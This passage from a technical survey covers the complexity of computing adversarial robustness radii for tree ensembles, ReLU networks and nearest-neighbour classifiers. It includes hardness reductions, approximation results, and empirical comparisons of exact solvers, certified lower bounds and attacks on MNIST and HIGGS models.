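Half of this radius comes from the dummies, which would obscure the difference between small and large hitting sets. To prevent this, we take many copies of the hitting-set problem, each with its own features but all with the same dummies. A thousand copies of the example have a radius between 2,000 and 2,002. The number of own-class points N remains polynomial in the size of the original problem, so its logarithm grows by at most a constant factor. So there is a constant c > 0 such that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio below c ln N unless P = NP.

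A greedy algorithm nearly matches this bound. For a fixed other-class point v, only flips towards v are useful. For each own-class point, such a flip either reduces the difference between the distances to v and to that point by 2 or leaves it unchanged. Every own-class point needs enough flips that reduce its difference, so this is set cover with elements that have to be covered several times. The greedy algorithm always flips the feature that reduces the difference for the most points that still need reductions. By the standard analysis of greedy covering, it uses at most 1 + ln N times as many flips as necessary. We run it for every v and keep the smallest result. With 54,000 own-class points, the ratio is at most about 12.

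The lower bound carries over to real-valued features if ℓ1 measures both the distance to the neighbours and the perturbation. We put x at the origin and the other-class point at (1, …, 1). Each b becomes an own-class point with 0.99 in the features of b and 1 elsewhere. While a feature of b is at most 0.99, it adds 0.01 more to the distance from the other-class point than to the distance from the own-class point. Once it reaches 1, it adds 0.01 less. Since b has an odd number of features, more than half of them must pass 0.99 for the other-class point to become nearer than the own-class point. The ℓ1 radius is therefore within 1% of the Hamming radius.

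### Three or more neighbours under Hamming distance

In a k-nearest-neighbour classifier with k ≥ 3, one class may not win the vote at any input, and Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether it can win is NP-complete. So if r* may be infinite, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a finite approximation ratio unless P = NP.

We can again make the radius finite, this time by adding distant training points. This step does not come from a published paper either. We add M features to their construction, all set to 0 in x and in every existing training point. We also add (k+1)/2 distinct training points of the class that might never win, each with a 1 in at least M − 1 of the new features. Moving x to one of these points changes its label, because together they form a majority of the k nearest neighbours. Until we change almost half of the new features, every old training point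 is closer than any new one, so the new points have no effect.

Suppose k = 3 and we want to know whether 50 of a graph's 100 vertices cover every edge. The original construction then has 102 features. If M = 100,000, the radius is at most 102 when the graph has the required vertex cover and more than 49,900 when it doesn't. Larger values of M rule out a ratio of d^(1−ε), as for tree ensembles. The same step works under ℓ1 if the training set may contain repeated points. The new points can then be at any distance we can write down, which rules out every polynomial ratio.

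### Euclidean distance with many neighbours

When k is part of the input, Barceló and colleagues prove that the Euclidean radius is NP-hard by reducing from clique. Their reduction doesn't separate the two cases by much. For cliques of q nodes in a graph with n nodes and g edges at each node, they show that the radius without a clique exceeds the radius with one by a factor of at least

√((q + 1)/(q + 1 − δ)), where δ = 2/(q(n + g − 3)).

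For triangles (k = 5) in a graph of 10 nodes with four edges each, this guarantees a gap of 0.8%. The true gap is 1.7%, since direct computation gives a radius of 2.872 for a triangle and 2.920 for three nodes with one missing edge. The guaranteed gap shrinks as the graph grows, and is below 0.01% for 1,000 nodes with 100 edges each.

The clique reduction therefore does not rule out any constant approximation ratio above 1. It does rule out an FPTAS, because the gap shrinks only polynomially as the graph grows. With a tolerance smaller than the gap, an FPTAS would still run in polynomial time and would decide whether the graph has a clique of the required size.

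A reduction from 3-SAT gives a much stronger but unpublished result. For a formula with v variables and m clauses, the features are t and z₁, …, zᵥ. The input is the origin, where we put M = 2v + m + 1 negative training points. With k = 2M − 1, the classifier labels a point positive if at least M positive training points are at least as close to it as the origin is.

| Positive training points | Number | At least as close as the origin if |
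|---|---|---|
| 1 in t | v + 1 copies | t ≥ ½ |
| 1 in zᵢ and −1 in t | one per variable | zᵢ − t ≥ 1 |
| −1 in zᵢ and −1 in t | one per variable | −zᵢ − t ≥ 1 |
| 3 in t, 1 for each plain variable, −1 for each negated one | one per clause | 3t plus the signed zᵢ ≥ 6 |

If t is below ½, the first group doesn't count, and the other 2v + m points are too few. If t is at least ½, the two points for a variable can't both count, because adding their conditions gives t ≤ −1. At most M points can then count, and reaching M requires exactly one point per variable and every clause point. We call a variable true if zᵢ is at least t + 1 and false if it is at most −t − 1. A clause with three false conditions would have a sum below zero, so every clause must be true. Conversely, a satisfying assignment meets all the conditions with t = 6 and each zᵢ equal to 12 or −12.

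It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether any input gets the positive label. To make the radius finite, we put another M positive points at distance D from the origin along a new axis. The radius is then D/2 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at most 6√(1 + 4v) if it is satisfiable. For v = 100 variables, that bound is about 120, while D can be a billion. Moving the repeated points apart by tiny amounts makes them distinct and preserves this gap.

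This does not conflict with the n^O(k) algorithm for the exact radius, because k grows with the formula. It remains open whether an algorithm running in f(k)·n^c time could reach a constant ratio.

### Knapsack problems allow any precision

When a radius is hard to compute only because the input contains large numbers, it is much easier to approximate. Calzavara and colleagues describe the pseudo-polynomial running time of their algorithm for large-spread boosted ensembles as a fundamental limitation, but the limitation applies only to computing the exact radius. Rounding the costs gives an FPTAS for these ensembles, as it does for linear models with unequal costs.

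For sums of stumps, Wang and colleagues use a fixed rounding step. This limits the absolute error but not the approximation ratio, so a very small radius might get a lower bound of zero.

To get an approximation ratio, we instead use the scheme for linear models, with distances in place of costs. This step does not come from their paper. The largest distance that any feature moves replaces the highest cost, and each stump gives at most one candidate for this distance. Under ℓ2, we apply the scheme to squared distances and get a ratio of √(1 + ε).

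The same scheme works for large-spread boosted ensembles if we choose at most one new leaf per tree. It is valid for radii below half the smallest gap between thresholds of different trees on the same feature.

The method also works for 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers with one training point per class and ℓ1 distance. We again try each feature as the one that stops partway between its values in the two training points, round the distances of the others, and use the chosen feature to make up whatever is still missing.

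### Comparison of the models

The table covers only cases where r* is known to be finite. If r* might be infinite, no finite ratio is possible for unrestricted tree ensembles, ReLU networks, or the nearest-neighbour classifiers whose feasibility question is NP-hard. Here d is the number of features, N is the number of own-class training points, c is some positive constant, and ε is any positive number. A "polynomial ratio" grows at most polynomially with the size of the classifier. All the limits assume that P ≠ NP.

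| Model | Norm | Exact radius | Ratio in polynomial time | Source of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, real features | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | polynomial | exact | – |
| Linear, yes/no features | unequal costs | weakly NP-hard | 1 + ε | derived here |
| Single tree | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | polynomial | exact | – |
| Sum of stumps | ℓ0, ℓ∞ | polynomial | exact | – |
| Sum of stumps | ℓ1, ℓ2 | weakly NP-hard | 1 + ε | derived here |
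| Large-spread boosted trees, small radii | ℓ1, ℓ2 | weakly NP-hard | 1 + ε | derived here |
| Tree ensembles, depth 2 or more | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | NP-hard | no polynomial ratio | derived here |
| Tree ensembles, any depth | ℓ0 | NP-hard | not d^(1−ε) | derived here |
| ReLU networks | ℓ1 | NP-hard | not 0.99 ln n | Weng and colleagues |
| ReLU networks | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | NP-hard | no polynomial ratio | derived here |
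| ReLU networks, features from 0 to 1 | ℓ0 | NP-hard | not d^(1−ε) | derived here |
| k-NN, fixed k | ℓ2 | polynomial | exact | – |
| k-NN, k part of the input | ℓ2 | NP-hard | no polynomial ratio | derived here |
| 1-NN, one point per class | ℓ1 | weakly NP-hard | 1 + ε | derived here |
| 1-NN, many points | ℓ1 | NP-hard | not below c ln N | derived here |
| 1-NN | Hamming | NP-hard | 1 + ln N, but not below c ln N | derived here |
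| k-NN, fixed k ≥ 3, repeated points | ℓ1 | NP-hard | no polynomial ratio | derived here |
| k-NN, fixed k ≥ 3 | Hamming | NP-hard | not d^(1−ε) | derived here |

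## Exact solvers and certified bounds on trained models

The models in the hardness proofs encode logical formulas and graphs. Training algorithms fit models to data, so they may never produce the difficult cases. Several groups have tested this by computing the robustness radii of trained models. They found the exact radius when a solver finished in time and otherwise computed upper and lower bounds.

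### The radius as a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues write the radius of a tree ensemble as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables may take only the values 0 and 1. The variables are

- the perturbed value fᵢ of each feature,
- a 0/1 variable for each test, which is 1 if the perturbed input satisfies it,
- a 0/1 variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the perturbed input reaches it,
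- a bound bᵢ on the change to each feature.

Linear constraints keep these variables consistent. Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 10 and a node tests whether it is at most 4. The test's variable a and the feature's value f then have to satisfy

(4 + γ)(1 − a) ≤ f ≤ 4a + 10(1 − a),

where γ is a tiny positive number. If a = 1, this confines f to the range from 0 to 4, and if a = 0, to the range from just above 4 to 10. Trees that share a test also share its variable.

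Linear constraints make each leaf's variable 1 if every test on the leaf's path has the required outcome, and 0 otherwise. For a leaf with variable r that requires a = 1 and a′ = 0, the constraints are r ≤ a, r ≤ 1 − a′ and r ≥ a − a′. Another constraint requires the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by its leaf's variable, to have the opposite sign from the original output.

As in the linear programs for convex regions, the objective is the sum of the bᵢ for ℓ1 and the largest bᵢ for ℓ∞. For ℓ0, each bᵢ is 0 or 1, and feature i may change only if bᵢ = 1. For ℓ2, the objective is a sum of squares, so the program is no longer linear.

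The program is about as large as the ensemble. For a thousand trees of depth 4 on 784 pixels, it has at most 32,568 variables and 111,569 constraints.

### How the solver searches

General-purpose solvers solve such programs by branch and bound. They first let the 0/1 variables take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on r*. They then choose a test variable with a fractional value and solve the linear program twice more, once with the variable fixed at 0 and once at 1. They drop a branch if it has no solution or if its lower bound is at least the size of the best perturbation found so far.

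The three trees that illustrated the clique formulation show how this works. Tree 1 adds −2 if x₁ ≤ 4 (leaf A) and +1 otherwise (leaf B). Tree 2 adds −1 if x₂ ≤ 3 (C) and +1 otherwise (D). Tree 3 adds −1 if x₁ ≤ 7 (E). When x₁ > 7, it adds +2 if x₂ ≤ 5 (F) and −3 if x₂ > 5 (G). Both features range from 0 to 10, and the input is (3, 1), which has a total of −4.

| Conditions fixed | Lower bound on ℓ1 | Next step |
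|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | split on x₁ ≤ 4 |
| x₁ ≤ 4 | no solution | discard |
| x₁ > 4 | 1 | split on x₂ ≤ 3 |
| x₁ > 4, x₂ > 3 | 3 | valid perturbation, so r* ≤ 3 |
| x₁ > 4, x₂ ≤ 3 | 1 | split on x₁ ≤ 7 |
| 4 < x₁ ≤ 7, x₂ ≤ 3 | no solution | discard |
| x₁ > 7, x₂ ≤ 3 | 4 | discard, since 4 > 3 |

Solving seven linear programs proves that the radius is 3. The initial bound is 0 because the relaxation allows the unperturbed input to be one quarter in leaf A and three quarters in leaf B. Splits like this across all three trees give a positive total without moving the input.

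The relaxation is weak on trained models too. Chen and colleagues tested it on boosted ensembles for nine public datasets. On MNIST, the relaxed program gave an average ℓ∞ bound of 0.003, while the true average was 0.011. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, the bound averaged 0.00035 and the true average was 0.0028. The relaxation also saved little time: on HIGGS it took 50 minutes per input, and the exact answer took 68. When the relaxation is this weak, the solver can discard few branches early, and the number of branches can grow exponentially.

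### Radii on a digit-recognition task

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models on 11,876 MNIST images to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then compared their robustness radii at 100 test images that every model classified correctly. For the two linear models, the boosted trees, the random forest and a classifier built from sixty linear functions, they computed exact radii with the commercial solver Gurobi. For a neural network with three hidden layers and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel (an RBF-SVM), they could find only upper bounds, using attacks.

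The boosted trees and the random forest had the smallest radii under all four norms, although they were among the most accurate models. The RBF-SVM appeared to be the hardest to fool, and the neural network did about as well as the classifier built from linear functions. However, better attacks could lower the figures for the RBF-SVM and the network, so the experiment does not prove that their true radii are larger than the tree ensembles'.

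The linear model trained with an ℓ1 penalty on its weights was much less robust than the one trained with an ℓ2 penalty. The ℓ1 penalty produces a few large weights and many zeros. By the hyperplane formula, the ℓ1 radius is the score divided by the largest absolute weight, so an attacker can change the score a lot by altering one heavily weighted pixel.

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) gives average exact radii for two tree ensembles on the same task. Each has a thousand trees of depth 4, and pixel values range from 0 to 1.

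| Model | Test accuracy | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 99.8% | 0.568 | 0.183 | 0.065 |
| Random forest | 96.3% | – | 0.194 | 0.121 |

Pixel changes that total, on average, little more than half of one pixel's brightness range can make the boosted model mistake a 2 for a 6 or a 6 for a 2. In an early version of their paper, Kantchelian and colleagues reported a median ℓ0 radius of 8 pixels for their own boosted model.

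These results address part of the objection to worst-case proofs. The robustness radius is NP-hard to compute in general, but the solver found it for a thousand trained trees, usually taking between a few seconds and half an hour.

### When the solver does not finish

Kantchelian and colleagues then trained a boosted model to resist changes to a few pixels. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels of every training image to mislead the current model, and added the altered images to the training set with their correct labels. The resulting model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary boosted model, and its ℓ0 bounds were higher than those of the RBF-SVM. Under the other three norms, its radii were smaller than the ordinary model's.

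The solver could not compute the hardened model's exact radii and was still opening new branches after a day on a six-core 3.2 GHz Xeon machine. The ℓ0 figures are therefore the sizes of the smallest perturbations found within an hour, which are only upper bounds on the radii. The hardened model had as many trees as the ordinary one, but a maximum depth of 6 instead of 4.

Running times can also drop sharply. In the early version of the paper, the search for the ℓ2 radius of the ordinary boosted model reached its one-hour limit on every image. Five years later, Zhang and colleagues solved the ℓ2 problem in 2.5 seconds on average for an ensemble with the same number and depth of trees. They used a newer version of the solver, 20 threads and a different trained model, and the effects of these differences can't be separated from the reported figures.

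### A lower bound from merging trees

For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues compute a certified lower bound on the radius under ℓ∞ instead of the exact radius. For a given budget ε, they discard every leaf whose box is further than ε from the input. If the input's current total is negative, they then take the highest remaining leaf value in each tree and add these values up. If the sum is still negative, no input within ε can have the other label. If it is positive, the test is inconclusive, because there may be no single input that reaches all the chosen leaves.

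To tighten the bound, they merge the trees in small groups, intersecting leaf boxes as in their exact clique algorithm. They can then merge the resulting larger trees in the same way, and the answer is exact when only one tree is left.

For example, take the input (11, 0) and three trees.

| Tree | Value at the input | Other leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 if x₁ ≤ 10 |
| 2 | −1 | +2 if x₁ > 12 |
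| 3 | −2 | +1 if x₂ > 3 |

With ε = 2, both +2 leaves are within reach, but the +1 leaf isn't. The largest reachable leaf values add up to 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, so the answer is "unknown". Merging trees 1 and 2 shows that no input reaches both +2 leaves, so the two trees together contribute at most 2 − 1 = 1. The sum is then at most 1 − 2 = −1, which certifies the input.

Without merging, the method can certify a budget of at most 1 here, while the true radius is 3. If we raise the threshold of tree 3 from 3 to 3,000, the bound stays at 1 and the radius becomes 3,000. The first level therefore has no finite approximation ratio, however well it does on trained models.

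Each extra level adds running time because the number of combinations grows. Chen and colleagues mostly merge groups of two to four trees, for one to three levels. They also tried using some of the overlaps between groups, by searching for the best sequence of leaf combinations in which each overlaps the next. On HIGGS this raised the average bound from 0.0022 to 0.0023 and the time from 1.3 to 22 seconds per input.

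With several classes, they bound the distance to every other class separately and keep the lowest bound, as for linear models. For each pair of classes, they negate one class's leaf values and pool the two sets of trees.

Their main example is an MNIST model with 200 trees per class, trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. On Xeon Platinum 8160 processors in 2019, computing a lower bound on the radius took 12.6 seconds per image, and the bound averaged 0.253. The exact solver took 615 seconds per image and found an average radius of 0.264. The method proved that 78% of the test images keep the correct label under every change of up to 0.2 per pixel.

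Across the nine datasets, the average bound was between 66% and 100% of the average exact radius for ordinary models, and between 70% and 100% for robustly trained ones. The largest speed-up was on HIGGS, where computing the bound for an ordinary model took 1.3 seconds, compared with 68 minutes for the exact radius. The percentages are approximate for the slowest models, because Chen and colleagues averaged the bound over 500 inputs but the exact radius over 50.

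### An attack that changes one leaf at a time

Zhang and colleagues use an attack to find an upper bound on the radius. The attack starts from an input that already has the other label and records which leaf it reaches in each tree. At each step, it considers the combinations of leaves that differ from the current one in a single tree. Among those that keep the other label, it moves to the one nearest to the original input, and it stops when no such move shortens the distance.

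In the first example, suppose the attack starts in the common box of leaves B, D and F, at ℓ1 distance 6 from the input (3, 1). Replacing D with C reduces the distance to 4, and replacing F with E reduces it to 3. Both changes keep the total positive, so the attack moves to the closer box, that of B, D and E, whose distance is the true radius.

The attack may also get stuck. Leaves B, C and F are at distance 4. Replacing F with E makes the total negative, replacing C with D increases the distance to 6, and no other single replacement gives leaves that overlap. The attack would have to replace leaves in two trees at once to reach the optimum, so it stops at a distance 33% above the radius. Zhang and colleagues make this less likely by running the attack from 20 random starting points and trying small random changes whenever it stops.

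General-purpose attacks that only query the model can get stuck on tree ensembles. An ensemble's output is constant within each box, so a small step usually doesn't change it, and following the decision boundary can lead into a corner. Moving to a new leaf can mean crossing a whole box and changing several features at once.

The attack is fast because it can skip most of the trees. A new leaf can shorten the distance only if it belongs to a tree whose box stops the current point from moving closer to the input. On MNIST, this left an average of 368 combinations to check at each step, and the attack stopped after about 159 steps.

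On the ordinary MNIST model, the new attack found perturbations averaging 0.029, about twice the exact ℓ∞ radius of 0.014. It took 0.24 seconds per image, while the exact solver took 375 seconds. The randomised attack that Andriushchenko and Hein developed for trees found perturbations 4 times the exact radius, and two general-purpose attacks found perturbations 8 and 14 times the radius. For random forests, the new attack was within 7% of the exact ℓ2 radius on all nine datasets.

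### How far apart the bounds are

Zhang and colleagues used the boosted models that Chen and colleagues had trained, so we can compare the lower bound, the exact radius and the attack directly. The table shows averages under ℓ∞, with the time per input in brackets. "Robust" models were trained to resist ℓ∞ changes.

| Model | Lower bound | Exact radius | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.053 (1.3 s) | 0.065 (29 s) | 0.097 (0.2 s) |
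| MNIST, 2 or 6, robust | 0.311 (29 s) | 0.317 (99 s) | 0.331 (0.3 s) |
| MNIST | 0.011 (9 s) | 0.014 (375 s) | 0.029 (0.2 s) |
| MNIST, robust | 0.255 (7 s) | 0.278 (13 min) | 0.298 (0.3 s) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.012 (7 s) | 0.013 (15 min) | 0.028 (0.4 s) |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust | 0.075 (13 s) | 0.078 (29 min) | 0.098 (0.4 s) |
| Webspam | 0.0002 (10 s) | 0.0008 (28 s) | 0.001 (0.05 s) |
| Webspam, robust | 0.011 (6 s) | 0.014 (51 s) | 0.016 (0.04 s) |
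| HIGGS | 0.002 (13 s) | 0.004 (52 min) | 0.004 (0.04 s) |
| HIGGS, robust | 0.005 (8 s) | 0.009 (45 min) | 0.010 (0.05 s) |

Robust training brought the bounds closer together on Fashion-MNIST, Webspam and both MNIST tasks. For the full MNIST model, the attack's perturbation was 2.6 times the lower bound before robust training and 1.2 times after it. On HIGGS, the ratio was about 2 before and after. The exact solver took longer on the robust models, except on HIGGS.

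The gap also depends on the norm. For the ordinary boosted model that distinguishes 2s from 6s, the averages were as follows.

| Norm | Lower bound | Exact radius | Attack | Attack ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 1.8 |
| ℓ2 | 0.058 | 0.183 | 0.245 | 4.2 |
| ℓ1 | 0.057 | 0.568 | 0.783 | 13.7 |

The exact radius grows almost ninefold from ℓ∞ to ℓ1, but the lower bound hardly changes. An ℓ∞ lower bound is also valid for ℓ2 and ℓ1, because the largest change to any one feature never exceeds the total, and here the methods designed for those norms improve on it only slightly. The difficulty is again the shared budget, because the changes that different leaves require may each fit within it but add up to far more, and a method that checks small groups of trees separately misses this.

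The exact solver took about 2.5 seconds per image under ℓ2 and ℓ1, compared with 29 under ℓ∞. This difference could not have been predicted from the worst-case results, since unrestricted ensembles are equally hard under all three norms, and sums of stumps are easy only under ℓ∞.

### Nearest neighbours

For Euclidean 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers, the radius can be computed in polynomial time, though this can still be too slow in practice. Wang and colleagues computed the exact ℓ2 radius at 100 MNIST images in 178 seconds with the full training set, on a server with one Xeon E5-2650 v4 processor and one V100 graphics card. Without parallel processing, one image took 8.3 seconds, or 37 seconds if they did not first sort the other-class points by distance.

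| Method, on 100 MNIST images | Average distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Bisector lower bound | 1.370 | 102 s |
| Exact | 1.491 | 178 s |
| Ten nearest other-class points only | 1.491 | 108 s |
| Nearest other-class point only | 1.530 | 44 s |
| Attack on a smoothed copy of the classifier | 1.616 | 164 s |

Solving the quadratic programs for just the ten nearest points gave the same average as the full computation. The remaining work was needed only to prove that no other point was closer. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the exact method took 131 seconds and found an average radius of 1.128.

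Much of the speed comes from solving the dual programs one multiplier at a time. In a test with a tenth of the MNIST training set, this was more than 60 times as fast as three standard solvers.

Wang and colleagues also compared the classifier with a small convolutional neural network under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. "Error under attack" is the share of test images that the model misclassifies already or can be made to misclassify by an attack. "Uncertified" is the share for which a verifier can't prove that the model's prediction is both correct and robust.

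| Dataset | Model | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Neural network | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 1-nearest neighbour | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Neural network | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-nearest neighbour | 23.47% | 78.25% | 78.25% |

The two figures for the nearest-neighbour classifier agree because its radius is computed exactly. For the network, 18% of the images remain undecided. The nearest-neighbour classifier is much more robust on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST its advantage under attack is less than four percentage points and its ordinary error is more than twice the network's. Wang and colleagues don't claim it is the better model, and they expect it to have a high ordinary error on more complex images.

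The robustly trained trees of Chen and colleagues did better than either model on MNIST. Their uncertified share was 22% at a budget of 0.2, twice the budget used in this comparison.

Exact computation soon becomes impractical as the number of neighbours, k, grows. The bisector bound takes about the same time to compute for every k, but the gap between it and the upper bound widens as k increases.

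Solvers can also handle some NP-hard nearest-neighbour problems. For yes/no features, Barceló and colleagues write the search for a nearest counterfactual as an integer quadratic program and as a satisfiability problem. The satisfiability version suits Hamming distance because two distances can be compared by counting how many features have certain values, and their solver handles such counting conditions directly. With one neighbour, they report computing explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of training points, even for NP-hard problems.

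### Practical limits and the next model

At 13 minutes per image, the exact solver would take about 90 days to compute the robust boosted model's radii for all 10,000 MNIST test images, if it handled them one after another. The lower bound would take 21 hours and the attack 53 minutes. For the robust model on the 500,000 HIGGS test examples, the exact solver would take more than 40 years, the lower bound seven weeks and the attack seven and a half hours.

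These estimates use measurements from 2020. Newer solvers and machines may be much faster, but a constant speed-up has limited benefit if the search grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble. On hardware of that period, the exact method was practical for spot checks on ensembles with hundreds of trees, and the bounds for whole test sets of moderate size.

When an exact solver finishes, it has proved the robustness radius of a particular model at a particular input, provided that the solver works correctly. NP-hardness does not make this result, or a certified lower bound, any less certain. If the search is interrupted, the best perturbation found so far gives an upper bound on the radius, and the branches still open give a lower bound.

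The running times come from a few dozen models, most of them boosted trees trained with the same library on the same nine datasets, so they are weak evidence of how long another model will take. The average ratio between a bound and the radius is also not an approximation ratio, because a lower bound that averages 96% of the radius on one MNIST model may be far too low for a particular image or for another ensemble.

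This uncertainty also arises outside artificial constructions, as the hardened model of Kantchelian and colleagues shows. They trained it on ordinary images with an ordinary boosting library, and its accuracy did not indicate that the solver would fail. People who care about the radius are also likely to train for robustness.

Only restricting the model itself can guarantee that exact verification will be fast, as Calzavara and colleagues do with large-spread forests. The exact solver ran out of time on some inputs to their ordinary MNIST forest, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm can determine robustness for every input to the large-spread forest of the same size.

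## Whether expressive power explains the hardness

The large-spread condition makes a forest's radius easy to compute by limiting where the thresholds in its trees can lie. This suggests that the radius may be hard to compute for ensembles, nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks because expressive models have complicated boundaries, which are hard to search.

### Expressive models with easy radii

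Here we call a class of models expressive if it can realise any labelling of finitely many distinct points. Euclidean 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers are expressive because they can store the points with their labels. Single decision trees are expressive too, because we can split between two points on a feature where they differ and repeat on each side until every leaf holds one point. We can compute the robustness radius in polynomial time for both classes.

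Ensembles of depth-2 trees are *not* expressive, yet their radii are NP-hard to compute. For example, no such ensemble can label inputs with three yes/no features as positive exactly when the number of ones is even. A leaf of a depth-2 tree tests at most two features, so flipping an untested feature doesn't change whether an input reaches that leaf. The flip does change whether the number of ones is even, so each leaf receives as many even inputs as odd ones. The ensemble's scores therefore have the same sum over the four even inputs as over the four odd inputs, but this labelling would require the first sum to be positive and the second negative.

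| Model | Realises any labelling | Exact ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | polynomial |
| Sum of stumps | no | polynomial |
| Ensemble of depth-2 trees | no | NP-hard |
| Single tree | yes | polynomial |
| Euclidean 1-nearest neighbour | yes | polynomial |
| ReLU network | yes | NP-hard |

Expressive power is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for hardness. A looser definition of expressive power doesn't explain the hardness either. If all the points have different values of some feature, an ensemble of stumps on that feature alone can realise any labelling of them. Stump ensembles and depth-2 ensembles would then both count as expressive, but computing the robustness radius under ℓ∞ is hard only for the depth-2 ensembles.

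The radius can also become harder to compute when the classifier has fewer inputs to label. For a Euclidean 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, computing the radius is NP-hard when the features are yes/no, but takes polynomial time when the same stored points classify all real-valued inputs.

### Many regions in a short description

A second explanation is that a tree ensemble can describe a complicated function compactly. Twenty trees with eight leaves each have 160 leaves in total, but allow up to 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations of leaves. The radius of an equivalent single tree would be easy to compute, but that tree may need exponentially many leaves.

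This explanation fits the finding that the radius takes polynomial time to compute when the number of trees is fixed. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Three trees with a thousand leaves each have 3,000 leaves in total, far more than 160, but at most 10⁹ combinations.

However, a model can describe many regions compactly without its radius being hard to compute. For example, a hundred stumps on separate features divide the input space into 2¹⁰⁰ regions, but sorting the thresholds is enough to find the ℓ∞ radius.

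Free binary decision diagrams are another example. They resemble decision trees on yes/no features, except that different paths may merge, and no path tests the same feature twice. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* shows that finding the fewest feature changes that flip the label takes polynomial time for these diagrams and for linear models, but is NP-complete for ReLU networks. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) reports the same pattern for finding the largest number of changes that *keeps* the label.

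The algorithm for diagrams works from the leaves upwards. For each node, it computes the fewest flips needed to get from there to a leaf with the other label. Taking the branch that matches the input's value adds no flips, and taking the other branch adds one.

For example, a majority vote over three features classifies the input (1, 1, 0) as positive. The diagram tests x₁ and x₂, and tests x₃ only if the first two differ.

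| Node | Flips if we keep the input's value | Flips if we change it | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 0 | impossible | 0 |
| x₂, after x₁ = 1 | impossible | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| x₂, after x₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |

The radius is 1. For a majority over 101 features, the diagram has 2,601 nodes, because each node only records how many ones and zeros have been read so far. A tree for the same majority needs more than 10¹⁵ leaves. The diagram describes those leaves extremely compactly, and its radius is still easy to compute.

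The same comparison gives another reason to doubt that a single property such as expressive power determines how hard a model is to analyse. Finding the smallest set of features whose values alone guarantee the label is easy for linear models but NP-hard for single trees, whereas counting the inputs that receive a given label is easy for trees but #P-complete for linear models.

### Choices that conflict

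The algorithm for diagrams relies on the rule that no path tests a feature twice. Without this rule, a diagram can encode a 3-SAT formula. It tests the three variables of each clause in turn, moving to the next clause as soon as one literal is true and ending at a negative leaf if none is. If the last clause is satisfied, it reaches a positive leaf. With m clauses the diagram has 3m tests, and some input gets the positive label exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The bottom-up algorithm fails here because it may treat the same variable as true in one clause and false in another.

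This suggests a third explanation, that the radius is hard to compute when a short description contains many choices that restrict one another. For example, there are three ways to satisfy the clause "p or q or not r", and each may rule out a way to satisfy another clause.

Both parts of this condition are necessary. The quadratic programs for Euclidean 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers have thousands of constraints on the same features, but each constraint is a linear inequality, so there are no alternatives to choose between. Stumps on different features offer choices, but under ℓ∞ a choice for one feature doesn't affect the others.

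In depth-2 ensembles, each tree offers a choice of leaves, and these choices can conflict because different trees test the same features. Large-spread ensembles keep the choice of leaves but remove the conflicts for small changes to the input, so small radii are again easy to compute under ℓ∞. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the only remaining difficulty is a knapsack problem, because the trees share one budget for changes.

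For k-nearest-neighbour classifiers with k ≥ 3, the explanation implies that the difficulty depends on the distance. Under Euclidean distance, we just have to choose which training points should be among the nearest, and for fixed k there are only polynomially many options. Under Hamming distance, we also have to choose which features to flip, and each flip moves the input closer to some training points and further from others. This fits the results of Barceló and colleagues, who found that computing the radius is easy under Euclidean distance and NP-hard under Hamming distance.

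ReLU networks can encode such conflicts directly. For inputs of 0 and 1, a ReLU computes "not x" as max(0, 1 − x), and "x₁ and … and xₙ" as max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)). *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* combines these to translate any logic circuit into a network of polynomial size. It also proves, under a standard type of assumption about circuit classes, that for networks whose weights have few digits, finding the fewest changes is harder in a parameterized sense with 36 layers than with 6. Networks of both depths can realise every labelling of yes/no inputs, so expressive power does not explain this difference either.

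### Combining easy models

If conflicting choices cause the hardness, combining several easy models should be enough to produce it. Bassan and colleagues show this for linear models with yes/no features. They prove, by a reduction from subset-sum, that finding the fewest feature changes that alter the prediction is NP-complete even when only two such models vote.

In one such pair, the first model accepts when the selected numbers add up to at least a target, and the second accepts when they add up to at most the target. If both models must accept for a positive label, the sum must equal the target. With the numbers 2, 7 and 9 and a target of 11, only selecting 2 and 9 gives a positive label.

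This hardness depends on the weights being large numbers. When they are small whole numbers, dynamic programming with a table indexed by the two scores solves the problem quickly. The hardness also depends on the features being binary. With real-valued features, two hyperplanes divide the space into at most four convex regions, so the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii are easy to compute.

A vote among many small models is hard to analyse even when all the numbers are small, as the depth-2 ensembles show. Bassan and colleagues extend this result to votes among linear models of constant size.

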